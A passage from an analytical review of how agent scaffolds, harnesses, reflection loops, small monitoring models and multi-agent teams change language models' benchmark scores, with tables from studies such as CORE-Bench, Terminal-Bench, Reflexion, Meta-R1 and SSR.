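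In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. On the corrected benchmark, Opus 4.5 solved 82 per cent of tasks in CORE-Agent and 90 per cent in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks out of 39. The two experiments don't show how much of the original 36-point gap came from errors in the benchmark, because many of the tasks were different, CORE-Agent had five hours for each task while Claude Code had 45 minutes, and only the Claude Code run had thinking turned on.

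The Princeton team suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had worked well for weaker models, might have held Opus 4.5 back. Their other suggestion was that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. They tested neither. Scores for other Claude models, from the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard* and from Nadgir and colleagues, fit neither idea neatly:

| Model | Version of the benchmark | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
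|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Original | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | Original | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 44.4 | 62.2 |
| Opus 4.5 | Original | 42.2 | 77.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | Corrected | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | Corrected | 100 | 92.3 |

Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so the instructions do not hamper strong models in general. GPT-5.4, however, solved 51 per cent of tasks in CORE-Agent and 95 per cent in Codex. Results can also differ between versions of one scaffold. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40 per cent higher in one version of Codex than in a later one, where it stopped after much less work. The scaffold clearly affected accuracy on this benchmark, but no scaffold was best for every model.

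Nadgir and colleagues also found that scaffolds with equal scores can solve different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 82 per cent in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, but the two runs disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks. They take this as a sign that scaffolds change which problems a model can solve. Luck could account for much of the disagreement. If every task had the same 82 per cent chance of success, two independent runs in the same scaffold would disagree on 11 or 12 tasks. The number expected by chance would be lower in practice, because some tasks are reliably easy, but repeated runs of each scaffold are needed to tell how much of the disagreement is due to the scaffolds.

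### Two readings of Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks at a computer's command line, from compiling software to breaking codes. Its leaderboard lists the same models in many different harnesses. A blog post, *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench*, collects these scores for Opus 4.6:

| Harness | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 76.4 |
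| ForgeCode | 81.8 |

The post concludes that scaffolding matters more than the choice of model. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reaches the opposite conclusion from 143 runs on the same leaderboard. He used a statistical method from educational testing that treats agents as test takers and gives each an ability $\theta$, the sum of three parts:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \delta_{\text{pair}}$$

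The last term, $\delta$, is how much better or worse a particular model and scaffold do together than expected from their separate effects. Differences between models accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ability, differences between scaffolds for 8 per cent, and $\delta$ for 4 per cent.

By Bulut's estimates, a better scaffold helps less than a better model, but its effect is not negligible. On a task that an average agent solves half the time, a model one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance of success to about 82 per cent, and a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise it to about 62 per cent.

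The blog post's figures and Bulut's can both be right. The leaderboard includes 55 models of very different strengths, so differences between models account for most of the overall variation even if one model's best and worst harnesses are far apart. Someone choosing between two leading models might well gain more by changing the harness. But the post's general claim goes too far, because it compares the gap between one model's best and worst harnesses with the small gap between successive models.

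Bulut's data are also observational, because teams choose which combinations to submit. He uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to show how misleading this can be. Across all 166 runs, scaffolds seemed to account for 38 per cent of the variation. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so there was no way to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Among the 35 runs with enough overlap between models and scaffolds to compare them, the scaffolds' share was 14 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 per cent.

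Different harnesses may still suit different models, even though the pairing term is small. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four harnesses with four models and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark. It also recorded whether each run ended normally and left a gradable result. A harness can do well on this measure without helping the model solve anything, and a run that crashes may still have solved its task. Part of a scaffold's contribution is therefore to help runs finish properly and produce gradable results.

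### Extra structure or extra tools

The GAIA benchmark tests general assistance, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The choice of scaffold changed Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points on the harder of two levels.

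That figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault. If they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. More seriously, the gap may not come from planning alone, because the ReAct agent had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus 4.7 did clearly worse in ReAct than in *both* of the others, as one would expect if the tools made the difference.

Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off, so a planner can supply reasoning that the model would otherwise have written in its chain of thought. His results are good evidence that a single score can badly underestimate a model, but poor evidence that a reasoning model needs a separate planner. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied across the scaffolds by only 4 points on the easier level and 6 on the harder one.

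The gap could be even larger before reasoning models. According to a 2025 paper by Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified when researchers made little effort to get the best out of it, and 62.2 per cent when they made a great deal.

### Tuning the scaffold and training the model

A scaffold can score well because its designers adjusted it to the benchmark. *Meta-Harness* (2026), for example, used an automatic search to find a better harness, and reports that the result did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The main change the search found was to collect basic facts about the computer, such as which tools are installed, and put them in the prompt before the model starts. This saves the model two to four turns of exploring, but it only supplies information and does not involve self-monitoring.

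*Task-CoEvolve* (2026), another automatic search, generated ten candidate harnesses and, following earlier work, used the same 89 tasks both to guide the search and to report the final score. The top score from such a search usually overstates how good the harness is, because it partly reflects luck and quirks of those tasks. To guard against this, METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of development tasks and then tests it on other tasks, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

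A company can also train a model to work in its own harness. Comparing that harness with a neutral one then partly measures the model's familiarity with the harness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) offers a rough check on this effect. It tested three models on AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each model's native harness, and in OpenCode, which belongs to none of their developers. Kimi-K2.7-Code's average score was 0.055 higher in its native harness than in Claude Code. But it was also 0.046 higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code, so familiarity can explain only a small part of the improvement. When only the best of three attempts counted, no model's score varied by more than 0.035 across harnesses.

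Training of this kind also makes a small difference between scaffolds harder to interpret. A model that practised in a harness with a to-do list may have learned to keep track of its tasks without one. It would then do equally well in a plain loop, as the absorption view predicts, even though the harness helped during training. A tie like METR's shows only that the finished model doesn't need the extra structure.

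### Minimal agents and harder tasks

Mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines, is the simplest serious rival to the large coding agents. *ProgramBench* (2026) describes a design in which the model issues a shell command on each turn and the program runs it. The program has no special tools for searching or editing, and no hand-written procedure for planning or review. *Harness Engineering* notes that the agent's developers report a score of more than 74 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and concludes that most of the machinery in commercial agents is overhead for benchmark purposes.

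This was not always true. The 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gathers published SWE-bench scores for successive models in different scaffolds. The last column of the table below gives the share of the worst scaffold's failures that the best scaffold avoided.

| Model | Worst scaffold (%) | Best scaffold (%) | Failures avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 38.8 | 20 |
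| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6 | 53.6 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2 | 77.6 | 16 |

The spread fell from 20 points to 4 between the two generations of Claude. Some narrowing is inevitable as scores rise, but the best scaffold also avoided a smaller share of the failures. This is limited support for Cherny's remark that the next model wipes out a scaffold's gains. The survey combines scores from different teams, and the scaffolds in the last row are mostly newer than those in the first, so the spread may have narrowed because bad scaffolds disappeared.

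On harder tasks, the differences can return. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a third agent called Pi, with 50 minutes for each task. They reported results for all 642 tasks and for the 51 hardest:

| Model | All tasks, worst to best scaffold (%) | Hard tasks, worst to best scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 to 96.6 | 84 to 86 |
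| Kimi K3 | 96.0 to 97.7 | 80 to 88 |
| Inkling | 84.1 to 91.6 | 41 to 63 |

The scaffold made almost no difference where the models solved nearly everything, but it made a large difference to Inkling, the weakest of the three, on its hardest tasks. Each model had only one counted attempt per task, so Kimi K3's gap of four hard tasks could be chance. Inkling's gap of 11 is less likely to be chance. Inkling did best in OpenCode and worst in Pi, although both have special tools for reading and editing, and its result in mini-SWE-agent was close to its best. So even for Inkling, more tools did not reliably improve results.

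Which scaffold works better can also depend on how hard the tasks are. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), four models averaged 89 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and 81 per cent in OpenCode, the larger scaffold, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode led with 79 per cent to mini-SWE-agent's 76. But harder tasks do not always favour the larger scaffold. On the research tasks in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), Opus 4.7 succeeded 68 per cent of the time in mini-SWE-agent and 62 per cent in Claude Code.

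Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but his results did not support this. On the harder GAIA tasks, with the faulty attempts removed, Opus 4.7 varied more across scaffolds than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 gained far more from the move to Claude Code than Sonnet 4 had. The trend towards smaller gains is therefore not general, and is clearest on a fixed set of coding tasks that models have nearly mastered.

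Scaffolds now seem to affect token use more consistently than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, while tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, and that failed runs typically produced more text than successful ones. This counts against the crudest deflationary view, because much of the extra computation evidently didn't help solve the tasks.

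Benchmarks also leave out much of what commercial scaffolds are for. *Harness Engineering* lists purposes such as protecting against destructive actions and helping a stuck agent recover. Most of these benchmarks start every task from scratch, so they cannot test the component hypothesis's prediction about lasting memory.

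## Which parts of a scaffold do the work

A scaffold can raise a model's score without any metacognition. In the auth.ts session, the scaffold supplied files, ran tests and kept earlier steps in the prompt, none of which required the model to assess its own work. Researchers can test whether a gain depends on such self-assessment with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and leaves the rest running.

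### Tools and stored text

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes context management with a single function. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the complete record of a task so far, the model reads only $\Pi(\mathbf{x})$, where

$$\Pi(\Pi(\mathbf{x})) = \Pi(\mathbf{x}).$$

The equation means that applying the rule a second time reveals no further text. $\Pi$ can drop old messages, summarise them or retrieve the relevant ones, and none of these requires a model to judge its own thinking.

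Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, make a more radical choice and keep the user's text out of the prompt altogether:

1. A program stores the text as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to read more of it.
2. The model writes code to inspect the text or split it up.
3. The program runs the code and returns a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
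4. The code can also call a language model on any piece of the text, thousands of times if necessary, and keep the answers in variables.
5. The cycle repeats until the code stores a final answer, which the program returns.

Versions without step 4 separate the benefit of storing the text from the benefit of the extra calls. GPT-5's scores were:

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Text stored outside | Stored, with extra calls |
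|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24 | 58 | 62 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 88 | 91 |
| OOLONG: label and count nearly every line | 131,000 | 44 | 36 | 56 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: compare nearly every pair of lines | 32,000 | 0.1 | 44 | 58 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they exceed its context window of 272,000 tokens. Storing them outside the prompt accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The same change raised the coding agent OpenCode from 0 to 94 per cent, so the benefit does not depend on the rest of this design. A different agent with an ordinary search tool scored 51 per cent. On OOLONG that search tool did not help (38 per cent), presumably because searching for the relevant lines is useless when nearly all of them are relevant.

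On OOLONG, storing the text lowered GPT-5's score, and adding the extra calls raised it again. Deciding what each line is about takes a language model, so without such calls, Qwen3-Coder's programs had to sort the lines by keyword. The extra calls divide up the reading, but the design doesn't require any call to check another.

A small reproduction, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), suggests that some models do better without the scaffold. Wang gave two other models 20 OOLONG questions each. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 per cent alone and 60.0 per cent in the scaffold. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1 per cent, but it had scored zero because it explained its answers at length instead of giving them in the required format, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of recursion. Letting the calls make further calls lowered both models' scores. In one of those runs, DeepSeek spent 12 minutes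 launching calls to verify answers it had already extracted. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that two further levels of calls raised GPT-5's OOLONG-Pairs score from 58 to 76.

### Reflection with an answer key

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early scaffold for reflection. A language model attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a model writes a short account of what went wrong. The program keeps up to three of these accounts in the prompt for later attempts. Much depends on the evaluator, although the process looks like a complete metacognitive loop.

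For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. The agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one, the error that caused most of the lost accuracy when models revised without help. Shinn and colleagues write that the agent corrected its mistakes without access to the right answer, but the evaluator used that answer to tell the agent whether its own was correct.

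An ablation in the Reflexion paper suggests that reflection helps to some extent. One version of the agent had its previous attempt in the prompt, and another also had a written account of what went wrong. The second version scored 8 percentage points higher on 100 questions. Both versions got the same verdicts on their answers, so the verdicts cannot explain the difference, but the extra computation spent on writing the account might.

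In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, a few lines of scaffold code monitored the agent and triggered reflection if it had repeated an action more than three times and got the same response each time, or had taken more than 30 actions. The model then diagnosed what had gone wrong. With reflection, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks across a dozen attempts. A comparison agent that restarted at the same points without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

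Without outside feedback, reflection has mixed results. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) had a model reconsider several of its own answers, which raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 57.5 to 60.8. The results on HotPotQA, however, suggested that reflection may do harm on that task. When the model combined its answers, it mostly did something close to majority voting. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a survey, concludes that self-refinement by reasoning models fails without outside feedback. That is too sweeping, since SCoRe trained a model to improve its answers by revising them without such feedback, but it is a fair warning about prompts that merely ask for reflection.

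### A small monitor beside a larger model

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-R1*, argue for separateness directly. They think reasoning models lack a dedicated meta-level, and they build one on Nelson and Narens's plan. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters does the mathematics, and a second model with 1.5 billion supervises it:

1. The small model restates the problem as what is known, what to find and what constraints apply. It rates the difficulty, which sets a reasoning strategy and a limit on the number of steps.
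2. A program counts certain words in each stretch of reasoning. Many uses of "let" or "assume" prompt a check for factual errors, and many uses of "wait" or "alternatively" prompt a check for poor strategy. A check also follows if too long has passed since the last one.
3. If the small model finds an error, it writes advice, and the program forces those words into the larger model's chain of thought.
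4. When the steps run out, the program inserts a sentence announcing that the thinking is finished, and the larger model has to answer.

The ablation removed one function at a time. The number of tokens used is in brackets:

| Version | School arithmetic (%) | Competition problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model alone | 94.2 (2,129) | 93.5 (3,844) |
| Complete system | 95.9 (691) | 94.5 (2,903) |
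| Without planning | 95.7 (983) | 94.2 (3,307) |
| Without monitoring | 94.5 (650) | 93.8 (2,770) |
| Without the forced stop | 95.8 (971) | 94.4 (3,096) |

Monitoring accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the total gain is only 1.7 points on one test and 1.0 on the other. The saving in tokens is much larger and does not depend on monitoring. Deflation cannot easily explain a system that does slightly better with a third of the tokens. However, the small model's judgements are probably not the reason monitoring helps. If they were, a better judge should help more, but replacing the 3-billion-parameter supervisor with a 14-billion-parameter one gained 0.1 points. Perhaps any interruption at that moment would help as much, which could be tested by inserting random advice just as often.

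### Voting on every step

In plain self-refinement, a model criticises its whole answer and rewrites it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SSR*, short for Socratic Self-Refine, look for the weakest step instead. The model first breaks its solution into small questions $q_t$ and answers $a_t$. It then solves each small question again $M$ times, given the steps before it, and the confidence in a step is the share of new answers $\hat a_{ti}$ that agree with the old one:

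$$c_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[a_t = \hat a_{ti}]$$

Suppose a solution has three steps and the model attempts each one five more times. The new answers match the original five times for the first step, twice for the second and four times for the third. The second step therefore has the lowest confidence, 0.4. The program takes the most common new answer to that step and asks the model to rewrite the solution so that it reaches this answer. In practice the model also judges which answers agree, because a program cannot always compare them. The best version, SSR-Plan, checks the overall plan first and examines single steps only when an ordinary critique finds nothing wrong.

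With GPT-5-mini set to reason little, the scores were:

| Test (%) | One answer | Vote over five answers | Plain self-refinement | SSR-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition problems | 83.0 | 90.1 | 87.0 | 92.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.0 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Zebra logic puzzles | 82.8 | 91.0 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Small Sudokus | 42.4 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 94.8 |

Voting, which involves no criticism of any answer, beat plain self-refinement on two of these tests and SSR-Plan on one. For the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, a vote over five answers did at least as well as a single run of any version of SSR on four of five tests. The comparison somewhat favors SSR, which can use far more computation than generating five answers takes. Shi and colleagues therefore also ran up to 64 samples of each method on AIME 2025, and report that SSR kept its lead when the methods used comparable computation. Part of that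 lead may come from how they chose the final answer, because they weighted SSR's answers by scores the model gave them but counted the ordinary answers equally.

SSR meets the definition of a metacognitive loop, because its assessment decides which step to revise. It also consists largely of voting, and if it treats the whole solution as a single step, it reduces to a majority vote on the final answer. A deflationist and a believer in metacognition can therefore both cite it in support of their view. To separate the effect of the assessment from that of the voting, someone would have to test a version that revises a random step instead of the least certain one.

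The benefit shrinks when the model already reasons at length. On 915 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5 at medium effort scored 27.98 per cent with one answer, 26.57 per cent after plain self-refinement and 29.61 per cent with SSR-Plan. SSR-Plan's gain over one answer is 15 questions, which could be chance.

### When several agents help

Agents in a team can criticise one another's work, but they can also search more places at once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, with the same tools and the same total budget. In one kind, the agents worked independently and a program joined their results. The other three had a coordinator, a debate among equals, or both.

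On average the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely by task. On financial research, where one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news, a team with a coordinator raised the score by 81 per cent, from 0.349 to 0.631. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which left less of the budget for crafting.

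Independent agents improved the financial score by 57 per cent without communicating, so about 70 per cent of the gain came from parallel research rather than supervision. Kim and colleagues also estimate, from the tokens in each run, that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. But the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, and the amplification factor did not significantly predict performance after controlling for other features of the teams.

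Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. That supports the absorption view, since stronger models pass this threshold on more tasks. But teams can also do worse when the single agent is weak. On command-line tasks, where single agents averaged 34 per cent, adding a coordinator lowered the score by 19 per cent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a limit on team size. In building web applications, the tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that.

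None of this tests debate against repeated sampling, because the independent teams did not vote. Kim and colleagues cite Smit and colleagues, who found that debate did not reliably beat a vote over one model's answers. Huang and colleagues had found the same with GPT-3.5. In Shi and colleagues' tests of GPT-5-mini, debate beat a five-answer vote by less than 4 points on four tests and by 28 points on the small Sudokus. The gap was likely larger on the Sudokus because a wrong solution is easy to recognise. Criticism should help most when an answer is much easier to check than to find. When most of the answers are wrong, voting should help least.

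### Proofs and proof checkers

Mathematics has an unusually good outside verifier in proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a formal proof only if every step follows. Such a checker can serve as the sound critic that LLM-Modulo requires. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, instead generates, verifies and revises its proofs in ordinary language. A language model does the verifying, and it can be wrong. Such a loop is metacognitive in form, even if a program runs its stages.

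The AI proofs of October 2026 are harder to classify, because they are strong evidence of what AI systems can do but very weak evidence about which part of the system produced the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) covers its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and the Lean version followed a day later. This order suggests that Lean confirmed a finished argument, though it does not rule out smaller checks along the way. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input. That model could have run as a single copy or as many agents, and a finished Lean proof does not show which.

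### Scaffolds that models write

Engineers designed most of these loops, but in a recursive language model the model writes the control flow, which splits the text, sets the questions for each piece and combines the answers. If the model writes a new program for each task, the skill belongs to the model, and the Python session is a tool, like the paper on which a person does long division. When an automatic search finds a good harness and engineers then run every task through it, as with Meta-Harness, the saved program is external structure even if a model wrote it. To test whether the skill belongs to the model or the program, one could delete the program and see whether the model writes an equivalent one.

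By that standard, GPT-5.2 had only part of the skill. Zhang and colleagues gave it long problems made of linked parts. It solved 38.7 per cent of them alone and 50.6 per cent when it could write its own control flow. Its score on chess problems rose from 36.6 to 93.0 per cent, perhaps because ordinary code can do much of the work in those problems, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent. When the researchers gave it hints about how to break up the problems, its mathematics score rose to 32.0 per cent and its overall score to 65.6 per cent.

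Training can supply some of what the hints did. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working in the scaffold. Its scores on four unrelated tests rose by a median of 28 per cent, and it made fewer mistakes running the session. *ThinkTwice* (2026) applies the same idea to reflection, training a model alternately to solve a batch of problems and to revise its own solutions. The instruction to revise never indicates whether a solution was right. This trains the model to do what began as a loop in a scaffold, although a program still has to prompt the second attempt.

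The components differ in how much they help and in whether their effect is metacognitive:

| Component | Typical effect | Metacognitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Search and other tools | Large when the model lacks the information, none when it must read everything | No |
| Text stored outside the prompt | Decisive when the input does not fit; can hurt when it does | No |
| Extra calls on pieces of a text | 3 to 20 points for GPT-5 | No, unless one call assesses another |
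| Verdict from an answer key, test suite or proof checker | Shows which answers to revise and protects the right ones | No, but it can drive a loop that is |
| Written reflection after an outside verdict | 8 points on 100 questions in Reflexion | Partly; the model diagnoses a failure that something else detected |
| Unaided review of a whole answer | Up to 21 points for GPT-5-mini at low effort; a loss of 1 for GPT-5 | Yes, when the review changes the answer |
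| Re-solving each step | 5 to 52 points for GPT-5-mini at low effort, under 2 for GPT-5 | Yes, though voting may explain much of it |
| Separate monitoring model | About 1 point in Meta-R1 | Yes in form; the effect of its judgements is untested |
| Vote over independent answers | 7 to 20 points for GPT-5-mini at low effort | No |
| Several agents | From 70 per cent worse to 81 per cent better | Mostly no; the largest gain came chiefly from parallel research |
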